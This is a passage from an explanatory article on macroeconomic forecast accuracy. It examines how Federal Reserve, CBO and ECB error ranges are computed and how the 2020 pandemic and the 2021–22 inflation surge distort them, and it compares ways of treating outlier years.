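Bias accounts for more. At eight quarters the average growth error was −0.80, meaning that forecasts were too high, and the RMSE was 2.20. The squared RMSE is 4.84, against a variance of 3.24 for growth itself. Of the excess of 1.60, bias contributes 0.80² = 0.64, or 40 percent. The general formula shows where the rest must come from:

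squared RMSE = variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance of the two + (average error)²

When a forecast's movements are unrelated to the outcome, its variance adds to the variance of the error. Over these twenty years, the two-year-ahead growth forecasts varied more than their weak relation to outcomes justified.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a two-year growth forecast, but it does not make the published RMSE wrong. An error range around a forecast should reflect how accurate such forecasts have been. A forecaster who always predicted the long-run average could justifiably use a narrower range.

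### How far ahead forecasts are informative

Two numbers calculated from twenty years of data can differ by chance, so Breitung and Knüppel built formal tests. One compares the mean squared error at each horizon with the variance of the outcomes. The other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. They start at the shortest horizon and move outward until a test no longer shows, at the 5 percent significance level, that the forecasts are informative. They treat the horizon just before that as the furthest informative one.

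They applied the tests to the average forecast in the quarterly Consensus Economics survey for the G7 countries and the euro area, from 1996 to early 2016. For quarterly GDP growth, the furthest informative horizon was two quarters in the United States and the euro area. The median across the eight economies was 1.5 quarters on one test and two on the other. For annual consumer price inflation, the median was three quarters on both tests.

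The inflation result is weaker than it looks. A forecaster who knows recent prices already knows part of next quarter's annual inflation rate, and Breitung and Knüppel expected forecasts to be informative for at least three quarters ahead for this reason alone. Beyond that horizon, the survey's forecasts mostly return to the average. The US inflation forecasts made in 2016 settled at about 2.3 percent, close to the test-period average of 2.27 percent.

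The two-quarter limit for growth is compatible with the five-quarter crossing in the Fed's record because they refer to different measures of growth. Breitung and Knüppel tested growth in a single quarter, which is noisy, while Q4-over-Q4 growth adds up four quarters, some of which may already be known. They cite Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), who found that forecasts were informative barely one quarter ahead for quarterly growth and about four quarters ahead for growth over a year.

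The tests also tend to stop too early when information fades gradually. Breitung and Knüppel simulated a first-order autoregression in which forecasts were informative at all four horizons they tried. With 50 or 100 forecasts, the tests detected this in only 1 to 3 percent of simulations, and the most common answer was one quarter. So their results are good evidence that little information remains after a few quarters, and poor evidence that none does. (The journal version, by Breitung and Knüppel (2021), also includes tests against the average known at the time, which removes the advantage of hindsight.)

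### Averages over several years

Budget offices care more about average growth over several years than about growth in one distant year, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assesses its forecasts by their multi-year averages. CBO (2023) reports the following RMSEs, in percentage points, for samples that start between 1979 and 1983, depending on the variable and the horizon.

| Variable | Average over two years | Average over five years |
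|---|---|---|
| Real output growth | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Forecasts of average growth and inflation were more accurate over five years than over two, because errors from good and bad years partly cancel in the average. Interest rate errors grew with the horizon, because rates can drift for years and the errors then cancel much less. The comparison slightly favors the longer horizon because the two-year sample includes forecasts made as late as early 2021, while the five-year sample ends with forecasts from 2018.

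If errors in separate years were independent and equally large, moving from a two-year to a five-year average would multiply the RMSE by √(2/5), or 0.63. The growth figure would fall from 1.3 to 0.8. It fell only to 1.1, which suggests that errors in different years lean the same way. CBO names changes in productivity trends as one cause of large errors, and a forecaster who gets the trend wrong is wrong in every year. (CBO updated this record in July 2025. CBO (2025) adds the Survey of Professional Forecasters to the comparison.)

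CBO's current ranges, which cover about two-thirds of outcomes, clearly reflect uncertainty about the trend. Its outlook reports derive these ranges by a different method. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) puts average growth in nominal GDP, which includes price changes, between 3.7 and 6.0 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026, and between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. The range is almost as wide after two years as after twelve, whereas independent yearly errors would have cut its width by more than half.

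The top of the two-year range implies a nominal GDP about 4 percent higher than the bottom does. After twelve years of compounding, the gap is about 32 percent.

CBO also adjusts its ranges for bias, which the Fed does not do. When the absolute value of the average error is at least 0.3 times the RMSE, CBO drops the highest and lowest sixth of the errors and uses half the distance between the remaining extremes, instead of the RMSE, as the width on each side of the forecast. The Fed's growth errors at eight quarters would meet this threshold, since their average is −0.80 and their RMSE is 2.20, a ratio of 0.36.

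### Why twenty years hold fewer than twenty observations

Annual forecasts made two years ahead cover overlapping periods. A forecast made in December 2013 for growth in 2015 missed the shocks of 2014 and 2015, and one made in December 2014 for growth in 2016 missed those of 2015 and 2016. A shock in 2015 whose effects lasted into 2016 therefore contributes to both errors.

In a yearly autoregression with coefficient φ, the two-year-ahead forecasts for 2015 and 2016 have errors ε₂₀₁₅ + φε₂₀₁₄ and ε₂₀₁₆ + φε₂₀₁₅. Both include the shock ε₂₀₁₅, so their correlation is φ/(1 + φ²), or 0.4 when φ is 0.5. Even the best possible forecasts have correlated errors when the horizon is longer than the time between forecasts.

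As with the pooled forecasters, the squared correlation is what counts for the RMSE. If ρₖ is the correlation between errors k years apart, the number of independent errors that would give an equally precise RMSE is

n / [1 + 2 × Σ(1 − k/n)ρₖ²],

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2 and so on. For two-year-ahead forecasts with φ = 0.5, twenty years are worth about 15 independent errors. For a slow-moving series with φ = 0.9, forecast three years ahead, errors one year apart have a correlation of 0.66 and errors two years apart 0.33, and twenty years are worth about 10. The standard error of the RMSE rises from 16 percent to about 18 percent in the first case and 22 percent in the second.

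Quarterly forecasts overlap much more. The ECB table uses 48 quarterly outcomes. Under the φ = 0.6 calculation above, the 48 errors at the eight-quarter horizon carry as much information as 11 independent ones, so the RMSE of 2.66 has a standard error of roughly 21 percent. Adding forecasts made in between helps little if the same events affect them all.

Overlap weakens the evidence of bias even more, because the precision of the average error depends on ρₖ itself rather than on its smaller square. The same twenty years carry only as much information about bias as about 11 independent errors in the first example and 7 in the second. Reifschneider and Tulip tested whether average errors differed from zero, allowing each error to depend on the previous one at horizons up to three quarters, on the previous two at four to seven quarters, and so on, up to a maximum of four previous errors. For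 the average error of −0.80 at eight quarters, they got a p-value of 0.45, so chance could easily have produced an average that far from zero.

Errors from efficient forecasts made h quarters ahead should be uncorrelated once they are h or more quarters apart, because the forecast periods no longer overlap. Chahad and colleagues found that ECB inflation errors met this condition at longer horizons but not at horizons of up to two quarters. ECB staff may have reacted too slowly to news, or several price shocks in the same direction may have arrived one after another.

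### From separate estimates to a curve

The Fed computes a separate RMSE for each horizon. This method is easy to explain and assumes nothing about how the horizons are related, but the resulting curve is not smooth. The growth RMSE falls from 2.20 at eight quarters to 2.05 at nine, although a more distant year should be harder to forecast. Most of this drop probably comes from a change of sources. The nine-quarter benchmark includes CBO and Blue Chip forecasts of year-average growth, which is easier to predict, and the eight-quarter benchmark does not.

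A forecaster who uses information well cannot get worse as the target date approaches, because she could always repeat her earlier forecast. This justifies requiring that the RMSE never fall as the horizon lengthens. The usual method replaces each RMSE in a run of horizons that breaks this rule with the square root of the run's average squared RMSE. For the Fed's growth forecasts, this leaves the first seven horizons unchanged and gives an RMSE of 2.12 at every horizon from seven to fifteen quarters. For inflation, it changes the RMSEs of 0.80 at one quarter and 0.75 at two quarters to 0.78 at both. These changes are small and remove meaningless differences.

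Sometimes the error really does fall at longer horizons, and a smoothed curve would hide this. For euro area energy inflation, the RMSE falls from 12.72 at five quarters to 12.23 at eight, which Chahad and colleagues treat as a sign that the longer projections are not optimal. Patton and Timmermann (2012), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, test for this using the fact that, as the horizon lengthens, the mean squared error of optimal forecasts should not fall and the forecasts should not become more variable. Such a test is worth running before smoothing.

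Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2020) estimate all horizons jointly in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*. They start from the fact that a long-horizon error is the final error plus all the earlier forecast revisions. For example, the FOMC's median forecast for 2024 growth was 1.6 percent in December 2022, 1.4 percent in December 2023 and 2.5 percent in December 2024, and actual growth was 2.5 percent. The eight-quarter error of +0.9 percentage points is the sum of revisions of −0.2 and +1.1 and a final error of 0.0.

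If forecasts are efficient, revisions are unpredictable and uncorrelated with one another, so the error variance at each horizon is the sum of the variances of the revisions made over that horizon. The curve therefore cannot fall as the horizon lengthens, and overlap between forecast errors is no longer a problem because each revision covers its own stretch of time. The model also uses recent revisions to forecasts of years that have not yet ended, which a table of completed errors cannot include. Clark, McCracken and Mertens also let the size of the revisions change over time, which matters for unusual years.

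Adding up the variances of successive revisions assumes that forecasts are efficient, so that the revisions are uncorrelated. Suppose two revisions in a row each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, because the forecaster moves only part of the way toward the news each time. The variance of their sum is 3, but assuming no correlation gives 2 and makes the error range 18 percent too narrow. ECB staff inflation projections have shown this kind of sluggishness up to three quarters ahead. Separate RMSEs for each horizon are noisier, but they include the effect of slow revisions.

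## How the pandemic years change the estimate

The pandemic years widened the Federal Reserve's error ranges much more at some horizons than at others. In the summer projections, unlike before 2020, the range for GDP growth is now almost as wide for the current year as for the next, and the range for inflation is wider for the second year than for the third.

Summer projections suit the comparison because they cover the same three horizons every year: the current year, the next year and the third year, or two, six and ten quarters ahead. The last pre-pandemic ranges are in the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2019). The 2020 *Minutes* have identical numbers for a window that moved forward one year but still ended in 2019. In July of the following year, the Federal Reserve (2021) published the first summer ranges whose window included 2020. The table lists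 RMSEs in percentage points for the current, next and third year.

| Outcome years | Source | GDP growth | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2015 | Reifschneider and Tulip | 1.40 / 2.06 / 2.19 | 0.75 / 1.04 / 1.04 |
| 1999–2018 | Federal Reserve, June 2019 | 1.3 / 1.8 / 2.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| 2000–2019 | Federal Reserve, June 2020 | 1.3 / 1.8 / 2.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| 2001–2020 | Federal Reserve, July 2021 | 1.5 / 2.0 / 2.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
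| 2002–2021 | Federal Reserve, June 2022 | 1.5 / 1.9 / 2.3 | 1.0 / 1.3 / 1.4 |
| 2003–2022 | Federal Reserve, June 2023 | 1.5 / 1.9 / 2.3 | 1.0 / 1.7 / 1.4 |
| 2005–2024 | Federal Reserve, June 2025 | 1.7 / 1.8 / 2.2 | 1.0 / 1.7 / 1.4 |
| 2006–2025 | Federal Reserve, June 2026 | 1.7 / 1.8 / 2.2 | 1.0 / 1.6 / 1.4 |

The range for next-year growth fell from 2.06 in the first row to 1.8 in the last, but that fall came before the pandemic. Between the first two rows, the years 1996 to 1998 left the window and 2016 to 2018 entered it. The sum of squared errors fell by 20 × (2.06² − 1.8²), or about 20, so the three departing years must have contributed at least that much, or a typical miss of at least 2.6 points a year. That fits the late-1990s pickup in productivity, which all the forecasters missed. The June 2019 row is the better baseline for measuring the pandemic's effect. Since then, the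 range for current-year growth has risen by 0.4 points and the range for next-year growth has not risen, while the inflation ranges have risen by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 points.

### One error in a sum of twenty

A single bad year has a different effect at each horizon, partly because its error differs and partly because the other errors do. Suppose nineteen years have an RMSE of r, and the twentieth has an error k times as large. The RMSE for all twenty years is then

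r × √[(19 + k²) / 20]

A single error twice the usual size raises the RMSE by 7 percent, one three times the usual size by 18 percent, and one 4.6 times by 42 percent. A 3-point miss, for example, therefore raises the RMSE by a much larger percentage at a short horizon, where errors are normally small, than at a long one.

For 2020, the forecast made at the shorter horizon had the larger error. The FOMC's median forecast in June 2019 was for 2.0 percent growth in 2020. In June 2020, during the economy's collapse, the median was −6.5 percent. Current data put growth at −1.0 percent, so the first forecast was 3.0 points too high and the second was 5.5 points too low. The second forecast was worse, even though FOMC participants knew about the pandemic by then, because they expected much less of the lost output to return by the end of the year than actually did.

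The June 2020 forecast of current-year growth missed by far more than the usual error range. That range was plus or minus 1.3 points, the RMSE for that horizon, so it would have run from −7.8 to −5.2 percent around the median. The miss was 5.5 points, or 4.2 times the RMSE, and a normal distribution would produce a miss at least that large about once in 40,000 forecasts. The miss on the June 2019 forecast was only 1.7 times the RMSE for its horizon, which should happen about once in ten forecasts.

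Policymakers did not trust the ranges either. All 17 participants judged uncertainty about growth, unemployment and inflation to be above its 20-year average, for the first time since the SEP began in 2007, and the Federal Reserve omitted the charts showing the ranges from its publication. Participants judged the direction of the risk less accurately. In June 2020, according to the Federal Reserve, 13 of the 17 thought growth was more likely to come in below their projections than above.

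### Growth with and without 2020

The published ranges can be taken apart to see how much of them comes from 2020. In the June 2026 table, the current-year RMSE for growth is 1.7, so the mean squared error is 2.89 and the sum over twenty years is 57.8. An error of 5.5 supplies 30.25 of that, more than the other nineteen years together. Without it, the RMSE is

√[(57.8 − 30.25) / 19] = 1.2

For next-year forecasts, the squared errors sum to 20 × 1.8², or 64.8, and the 2020 error of −3.0 accounts for 9 of that. Without it, the RMSE falls from 1.8 to √(55.8/19), or 1.7. Removing 2020 therefore cuts the current-year range by almost 30 percent and the next-year range by about 5 percent. If forecasters in mid-2018 also expected growth of about 2 percent in 2020, the third-year range would fall only from 2.2 to between 2.1 and 2.2.

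This calculation uses the FOMC's errors in place of an average over several forecasters, some of whom finish their summer forecasts well before the FOMC does. In the spring of 2020, a few weeks made a big difference to forecasts. If the forecasters' typical miss was 5.0 points instead of 5.5, the range without 2020 is 1.3, and if it was 6.0, the range is 1.1.

The July 2021 table offers a rough check. When 2020 entered the window and 2000 left it, the current-year range rose from 1.3 to 1.5, which adds 20 × (1.5² − 1.3²), or 11.2, to the sum of squared errors. This implies an error for 2020 of about 3.3 points (2.4 to 4.1 given the rounding), or somewhat more if forecasters also missed growth in 2000. The Federal Reserve listed 2020 growth as −2.4 percent at that time, which puts the FOMC's own error at 4.1 points. The other forecasters probably did a little better than the FOMC, so 1.3,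 which was also the range before the pandemic, may be closer to the truth than 1.2.

The choice of GDP figure matters even more. The first official estimate of 2020 growth was −2.5 percent. Compared with that estimate, the June 2020 median forecast had an error of +4.0 percentage points and the June 2019 median an error of −4.5, so the error was larger at the longer horizon. The next table uses these errors in the June 2026 calculation and leaves the other nineteen years unchanged. It also repeats the removal of 2020 for the July 2021 ranges, using the −2.4 percent estimate of 2020 growth from that time.

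| Calculation | Current year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 ranges as published | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| The same without 2020 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| The same with the first estimate of 2020 growth | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| July 2021 ranges as published | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| The same without 2020 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| June 2019 ranges as published | 1.3 | 1.8 |

If the June 2026 ranges are calculated with the first estimate of 2020 growth, they are almost the same as the July 2021 ranges. This suggests that much of the flattening since 2021 comes from the revision of that one figure, which raised the current-year range and lowered the next-year range.

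Errors from other years also affected the ranges. The June 2023 median forecast for growth in 2023 was 1.0 percent and the economy grew 3.2 percent, a current-year error of +2.2 percentage points. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either, because the Federal Reserve had already raised its 2020 figure to −1.5 percent by June 2023, when the range was still 1.5. Still, nothing else in the record could as easily have moved the two ranges in opposite directions.

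The ranges also fit the Fed's practice of measuring errors against revised data. Removing the pandemic-year errors, measured against revised data, from the published 1.7 and 1.8 leaves 1.2 and 1.7, which is close to the 2019 pattern. If those errors were measured against the first estimate instead, removing them would leave about 1.5 at both horizons, a pattern not found in any earlier window.

### The bump at two quarters

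The summer ranges cover only three forecast horizons. The FOMC's projections show in more detail which horizons 2020 affects, because participants forecast that year's growth in most quarterly rounds from 2019 on. The median forecast was 1.9 percent in March 2019, 2.0 percent in both June and December 2019, −6.5 percent in June 2020, and −3.7 percent in September 2020.

The table below shows the Fed's RMSEs for 1996 to 2015 recalculated with each of these errors added as a twenty-first observation. No published range uses this combination of years, so the table is only an illustration, but it holds everything else fixed.

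| Horizon (quarters) | RMSE, 1996–2015 | Error for 2020, revised figure (−1.0) | RMSE with 2020 added | Error for 2020, first estimate (−2.5) | RMSE with 2020 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | +2.7 | 1.36 | +1.2 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.40 | +5.5 | 1.82 | +4.0 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1.75 | −3.0 | 1.83 | −4.5 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 2.06 | −3.0 | 2.11 | −4.5 | 2.24 |
| 7 | 2.13 | −2.9 | 2.17 | −4.4 | 2.29 |

When errors are measured against the revised figure, 2020 raises the curve almost entirely at two quarters. Including that year reduces the curve's rise between two and four quarters from 0.35 points to 0.01. When errors are measured against the first estimate, 2020 raises the curve by about 0.2 points at every horizon from two quarters on, so its slope changes little.

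The pandemic flattened the summer curve but made the winter curve slightly steeper. Winter projections look zero, four, eight and twelve quarters ahead, skipping the two-quarter horizon. In the December 2020 SEP, the Federal Reserve gave winter growth ranges of 0.8, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.0 for the years 2000 to 2019. Four years later, with 2020 in the window, they were 0.8, 1.7, 2.1 and 2.3. The current-year range did not change because by mid-December 2020 only the fourth quarter was still unknown.

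### Why inflation has a hump

Adding 2020 to the window barely changed the error ranges for inflation forecasts. The current-year range rose from 0.7 to 0.8, and the other two stayed at 1.0. The large errors came in 2021 and 2022 and were all in the same direction.

In June 2020 policymakers' median projection for PCE inflation was 1.6 percent in 2021 and 1.7 percent in 2022. None of the 17 participants thought inflation was more likely to exceed their projections than to fall short. The median for 2021 rose from 2.4 percent in March 2021 to 3.4 percent that June (Advisor Perspectives 2021). The median for 2022 reached 4.3 percent in March 2022 and 5.2 percent in June, according to the Federal Reserve. The June 2020 projection for 2022 was therefore 3.5 percentage points below the one policymakers made halfway through that year.

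The changes in the published ranges give a rough measure of the errors for consumer prices. When 2021 entered the window, the next-year range rose from 1.0 to 1.3. The sum of squared errors therefore rose by 20 × (1.3² − 1.0²), or 13.8, which implies an error of about 3.7 points. The same calculation gives the following error sizes for every horizon, in percentage points.

| Year entering the window | Current-year forecast | Next-year forecast | Third-year forecast |
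|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | less than 2.0 | 4.9 | less than 2.4 |

Rounding in the published ranges could move any of these estimates by up to 0.8 points. The estimates also leave out the errors of the year that dropped out of the sample each time, so the actual forecast errors were probably a little larger.

For 2021, errors grew with the forecast horizon, as one would expect. They were smallest for the June 2021 forecasts, made after several months of rising prices, and largest for those made two years earlier. Including 2021 raised the ranges to 1.0, 1.3 and 1.4, which still increased with the horizon. The hump appeared a year later, when including 2022 raised the second-year range from 1.3 to 1.7 and left the other two unchanged.

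The current-year range stayed the same because, by June 2022, inflation was already high and the forecasts largely reflected it.

The third-year range stayed at 1.4, which is much harder to explain. Its forecasts for 2022 date from mid-2020, when the FOMC's median was 1.7 percent and nobody expected a surge. Even an error of 3.5 points should have raised the range to 1.6, and an error of 4.9 points, as in the second year, would have raised it to about 1.8. Dropping 2002 from the sample could have offset the smaller increase only if forecasters had missed that year's inflation by more than about 2.5 points, two and a half times the usual error at that horizon.

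The most likely explanation is a gap in the data. The third-year summer range uses only the Administration's forecast, while the second-year range uses several forecasters. If the record has no Administration forecast from mid-2020, the third-year figure includes no error for 2022, which would produce the published pattern. The Fed does not discuss this in its notes to the table.

If this is right, the hump does not mean that inflation is harder to forecast six quarters ahead than ten. With 2022 in all three columns, the ranges would probably be close to 1.0, 1.7 and 1.8, a curve that rises and levels off. The ECB's record points the same way. Its RMSE for euro area inflation, over a period that includes the surge, rises to about 2.7 at seven quarters and then stays there. (The third-year range for growth also behaves oddly. A mid-2018 forecast of about 2 percent would have missed 2020 by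 more than 4 points on the data of July 2021, enough to raise the range from 2.0 to about 2.2. The published range did not move until June 2022, when it jumped to 2.3. It is the least reliable column in the table.)

Removing 2021 and 2022 from the June 2026 ranges gives a rough estimate of inflation errors in the other years. For the next-year forecast, the sum of squares is 20 × 1.6², or 51.2, and the two years account for about 37.8 of it, nearly three-quarters. The remaining eighteen years have an RMSE of √(13.4/18), or 0.9. The same subtraction gives about 0.8 for the current year and 1.0 for the third, so the two years account for the whole hump in errors at the next-year horizon. These figures are close to the 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0 of June 2019, though rounding alone could put the next-year figure anywhere between 0.5 and 1.1.

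### How long the years stay

The Fed gives every year in its window equal weight, so an error from June 2020 will count as much in 2039 as it did in 2021. The summer 2040 ranges will be the last to include the outcome for 2020, and the summer 2041 ranges will cover 2021 to 2040.

If the other years resemble the recent past, the current-year range for growth will then drop from 1.7 to 1.2 in one step, even if forecasters have not improved. The inflation ranges will fall in two steps, when 2021 leaves the sample in 2042 and 2022 leaves it in 2043, and the next-year range could fall from 1.6 to about 0.9.

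The financial crisis will leave the window sooner: the outcome for 2008 drops out in 2029 and the one for 2009 in 2030. The pandemic years will then be the only extreme ones left, unless there has been another by then.

Reifschneider and Tulip found the same effect when the financial crisis entered the sample. Using the same data definitions, they compared RMSEs for 1996 to 2015 with RMSEs for 1988 to 2007, roughly the sample behind the first ranges in the SEP. Errors were substantially larger in the later sample, especially for GDP growth and unemployment. The crisis was the main event that only the later sample included. They warned that the estimates could change again, and the pandemic changed them within five years.

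The crisis and the pandemic affected the average error differently. For 1996 to 2015, average growth errors were −0.34 points at two quarters, −0.71 at six and −0.90 at ten, so forecasts were too high on average at every horizon, and more so further ahead. Reifschneider and Tulip attribute much of this to rare events, including the crisis and the slump after it. The pandemic errors change sign with the horizon. Adding the 2020 error of +5.5 to the two-quarter record would move its average from −0.34 to −0.06, so one forecast that was far too pessimistic would make twenty years of mostly optimistic forecasts look almost unbiased. At six quarters, adding the error of −3.0 would move the average from −0.71 to −0.82.

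A wider error range also changes what policymakers mean when they describe uncertainty. In June 2019, a participant who called uncertainty about current-year growth "broadly similar" to the 20-year average was accepting a range of plus or minus 1.3 percentage points. In June 2026, the same answer meant plus or minus 1.7 points. The median projection for 2026 growth was 2.2 percent, so the Federal Reserve's range ran from 0.5 to 3.9 percent. If the error sample had excluded 2020, the range would have run from 1.0 to 3.4 percent.

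Including 2020 also makes the 70 percent label inaccurate for current-year growth. If errors in ordinary years are normal with an RMSE of 1.2, a range of plus or minus 1.7 contains about 84 percent of outcomes. For next-year growth, removing 2020 narrows the range only from 1.8 to 1.7, so coverage stays close to 70 percent. The published ranges therefore overstate the usual uncertainty about the current year but are about right for the next.

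## Choosing how to treat unusual years

Anyone who computes an error range has to decide how to treat a year like 2020, and each choice implies a view of how often such years occur. Six treatments have been used or proposed. Their results are similar for an ordinary year but very different for a disaster.

### Full weight for every year

The Federal Reserve gives each of the last 20 outcome years a weight of one-twentieth. For 2020, this amounts to assuming that an error of that size will come once every twenty years. Someone who believes in a different rate, p, can change the weight:

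mean squared error = (1 − p) × (mean squared error of the other years) + p × (error for 2020)²

If we again assume that every forecaster's error was 5.5 points, the same as the FOMC's, the mean squared error for the other nineteen years used to calculate the June 2026 range for current-year growth is about 1.45.

| Assumed frequency of a year like 2020 | RMSE for current-year growth |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (the Fed's weighting) | 1.7 |
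| 1 in 50 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 |
| Never | 1.2 |

Assuming that unusual years occur one year in twenty rather than one in a hundred changes the estimated range by 0.4 points, as much as the published range has widened since 2019.

The best argument for equal weights is that they leave no room for discretion. An institution that evaluates its own forecasts has an incentive to call its worst errors exceptional. The Fed chose its rule before the pandemic, so it did not have to decide, after seeing the errors, which years were too unusual to count.

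The weakness is that a twenty-year window usually contains too many or too few crises. If crises occur independently at an average rate of one year in twenty, a window contains exactly one 38 percent of the time, none 36 percent, and two or more 26 percent. In June 2020 the Fed's window held no error of comparable size at the two-quarter horizon, and the range was too narrow; the window now includes one.

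### Dropping the years, or trimming the errors

*The performance of Eurosystem/ECB staff projections for economic growth* (Page, 2024) excludes the outliers of the financial crisis from its benchmark for ECB staff's growth forecasts. It compares the errors since 2021 with the average absolute error (the average miss, ignoring signs) for the rest of 1999 to 2019. Against this benchmark, forecasts for the next quarter were more accurate than usual, apart from some in 2021. Forecasts one year ahead were less accurate than usual in 2022 and early 2023, when staff overestimated growth and underestimated inflation.

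The year 2020 is left out because a single forecast error from that year would greatly inflate the RMSE. In March 2020, ECB staff projected growth of 0.1 percent for the second quarter, and the economy shrank by 11.1 percent, an error of −11.2 points. Suppose, for illustration, that all 84 quarterly errors from 1999 to 2019 had been 0.3 points in size. Adding the 2020 error would raise the average absolute error from 0.3 to 0.43 and the RMSE from 0.3 to 1.25, so almost all later errors would look small compared with the RMSE.

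Leaving crises out of the benchmark lowers it and makes it harder to beat. The good result for next-quarter forecasts is therefore more convincing, and "worse than usual" in 2022 meant worse than in calm years. Page also removes the part of each one-year-ahead error that came from wrong assumptions about energy prices, interest rates and foreign demand. The remaining error exceeded its average for the non-crisis years from 2003 to 2019 in only four quarters. Both comparisons set fairly normal years against normal years, so they are useful for judging the staff's skill but provide little information about how far a forecast can miss.

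The ECB also corrects for exceptional events when it sets its published ranges. Under a procedure it described in December 2009, the width of a range was twice the average absolute error after this correction. If errors are normally distributed, such a range contains about 57 percent of outcomes, so it is narrower than the Fed's would be for the same past errors. Since 2023, the ECB's charts have shown symmetric 30, 60 and 90 percent probability bands, which staff derive from past errors after adjusting for outliers.

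Dropping an error requires a reason other than its size, because removing large errors makes any forecast record look more accurate than it was. For example, in a long run of normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, deleting the largest 5 percent in absolute value lowers the RMSE from 1 to 0.87. A range of plus or minus 0.87 would contain about 62 percent of future errors, compared with 68 percent for a range of plus or minus 1.

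A rule that excludes errors by size can also remove different years at different horizons. Measured against current data, the 2020 growth error was nearly four times the usual size at two quarters and less than twice the usual size at four. A rule that excludes errors more than three times the usual size would therefore drop 2020 at two quarters but keep it at four, so the two estimates would cover different years. Choosing the excluded years in advance and using the same list at every horizon avoids this.

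Dropping 2021 and 2022 from the inflation record can understate the risk of large forecast errors, because an energy shock can recur even if it is unlikely to coincide with a pandemic again. Another energy shock came four years after 2022, when a war in the Middle East cut oil supplies. US consumer prices rose 4.1 percent in the year to May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve. FOMC participants raised their median projection for 2026 inflation from 2.7 percent in March to 3.6 percent in June, a change almost as large as the full width of the error range for the current year.

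### Measures that resist outliers

Other measures of typical error size are much less sensitive to extreme errors than the RMSE. In an invented example, ten forecasts have absolute errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9 and 5.5.

| Measure | All ten errors | Largest error 20 instead of 5.5 | Without the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 1.99 | 6.40 | 1.01 |
| Average absolute error | 1.34 | 2.79 | 0.88 |
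| Median absolute error × 1.48 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| Smallest range holding at least 70 percent of the errors | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The median absolute error is the middle value when the errors are ranked by size, here halfway between 0.8 and 0.9. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its average, so multiplying the median by 1/0.674, or 1.48, gives an estimate of the standard deviation. The last row is a quantile, the value below which a given share of the errors falls. It directly gives a range that held 70 percent of past outcomes and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

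Neither measure requires deciding which years are unusual. A crisis year counts as one large error, however large it is. The CBO's adjustment for biased forecasts works on the same principle.

When errors are normal, the median absolute error uses the data only about 37 percent as efficiently as the RMSE, so it is about as precise with twenty years of errors as the RMSE is with seven. With twenty independent errors, its standard error is about 26 percent of its value, against 16 percent for the RMSE. The average absolute error is about 88 percent as efficient as the RMSE. An extreme year affects it less than the RMSE but more than the median absolute error.

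Quantiles estimated from a small number of errors are unreliable in the tails. With twenty errors, a 99 percent range can only be a guess based on the largest error, and there is an 82 percent chance that all twenty lie inside the true range. Economists who study recessions partly get around this by letting the quantiles depend on current conditions. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) found in *Vulnerable Growth* that the lower quantiles of future US growth fall sharply when financial conditions tighten, while the upper ones barely move. This helps with crises that begin in credit markets, but financial conditions gave no useful warning of the COVID-19 pandemic.

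### Modelling the volatility

Central banks also derive ranges from statistical models, where the extreme months of the pandemic cause a second problem by distorting the model itself. The standard model is the vector autoregression (VAR), which extends the autoregression described earlier to several series and predicts each from recent values of all of them.

Two extreme months can move an estimate of persistence from 0.5 to about zero, even in a sample with 200 ordinary months. In an autoregression with one lag, the estimate is roughly the sum of yₜ × yₜ₋₁ divided by the sum of yₜ₋₁², with y measured from its average. Over 200 ordinary months with a variance of 1 and persistence of 0.5, the sums are about 100 and 200. Adding a month of −15 followed by one of +8 changes the first sum by −120 and the second by 225 + 64, so the estimate becomes −20/489, or about −0.04.

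Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, keep the extreme months but tell the model that their shocks were drawn from a wider distribution. The shocks in every month have the usual variances and correlations, multiplied by a scale factor that equals 1 until February 2020. March, April and May 2020 each get their own factor, which the data determine. After May, the excess shrinks at a constant monthly rate:

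scale j months after May 2020 = 1 + (scale in May − 1) × ρʲ

If the May factor were 10 and ρ were 0.8 (illustrative values), shocks would still be 3.4 times their usual size after six months and 1.6 times after a year. Because the model allows for much larger shocks in those months, the data from them have little influence on the estimated relationships between the series.

Lenza and Primiceri applied this method to monthly US data. They found that dropping the extreme months gave acceptable estimates of the relationships between variables, but that forecasts made this way during the pandemic vastly understated the uncertainty. This finding concerns forecasts made while volatility was still high. Once the scale factor has decayed to 1, their model gives ranges about as narrow as if those months had never happened, and it allows no chance of another such episode. Using it for a forecast made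 in 2026 is therefore close to dropping 2020.

In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) conclude that leaving a few extreme months out of the estimation is a promising alternative to elaborate modelling of outliers. They excluded a few crisis months when estimating a model they had built years earlier, which combines eleven monthly and quarterly US series, and otherwise left it unchanged. The model forecast badly in the second quarter of 2020, but after that it was about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

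This contradicts Lenza and Primiceri less than it seems to. Matching the survey's median tests only central forecasts, over a handful of rounds after a single event. A model can have good central forecasts but ranges that are far too narrow.

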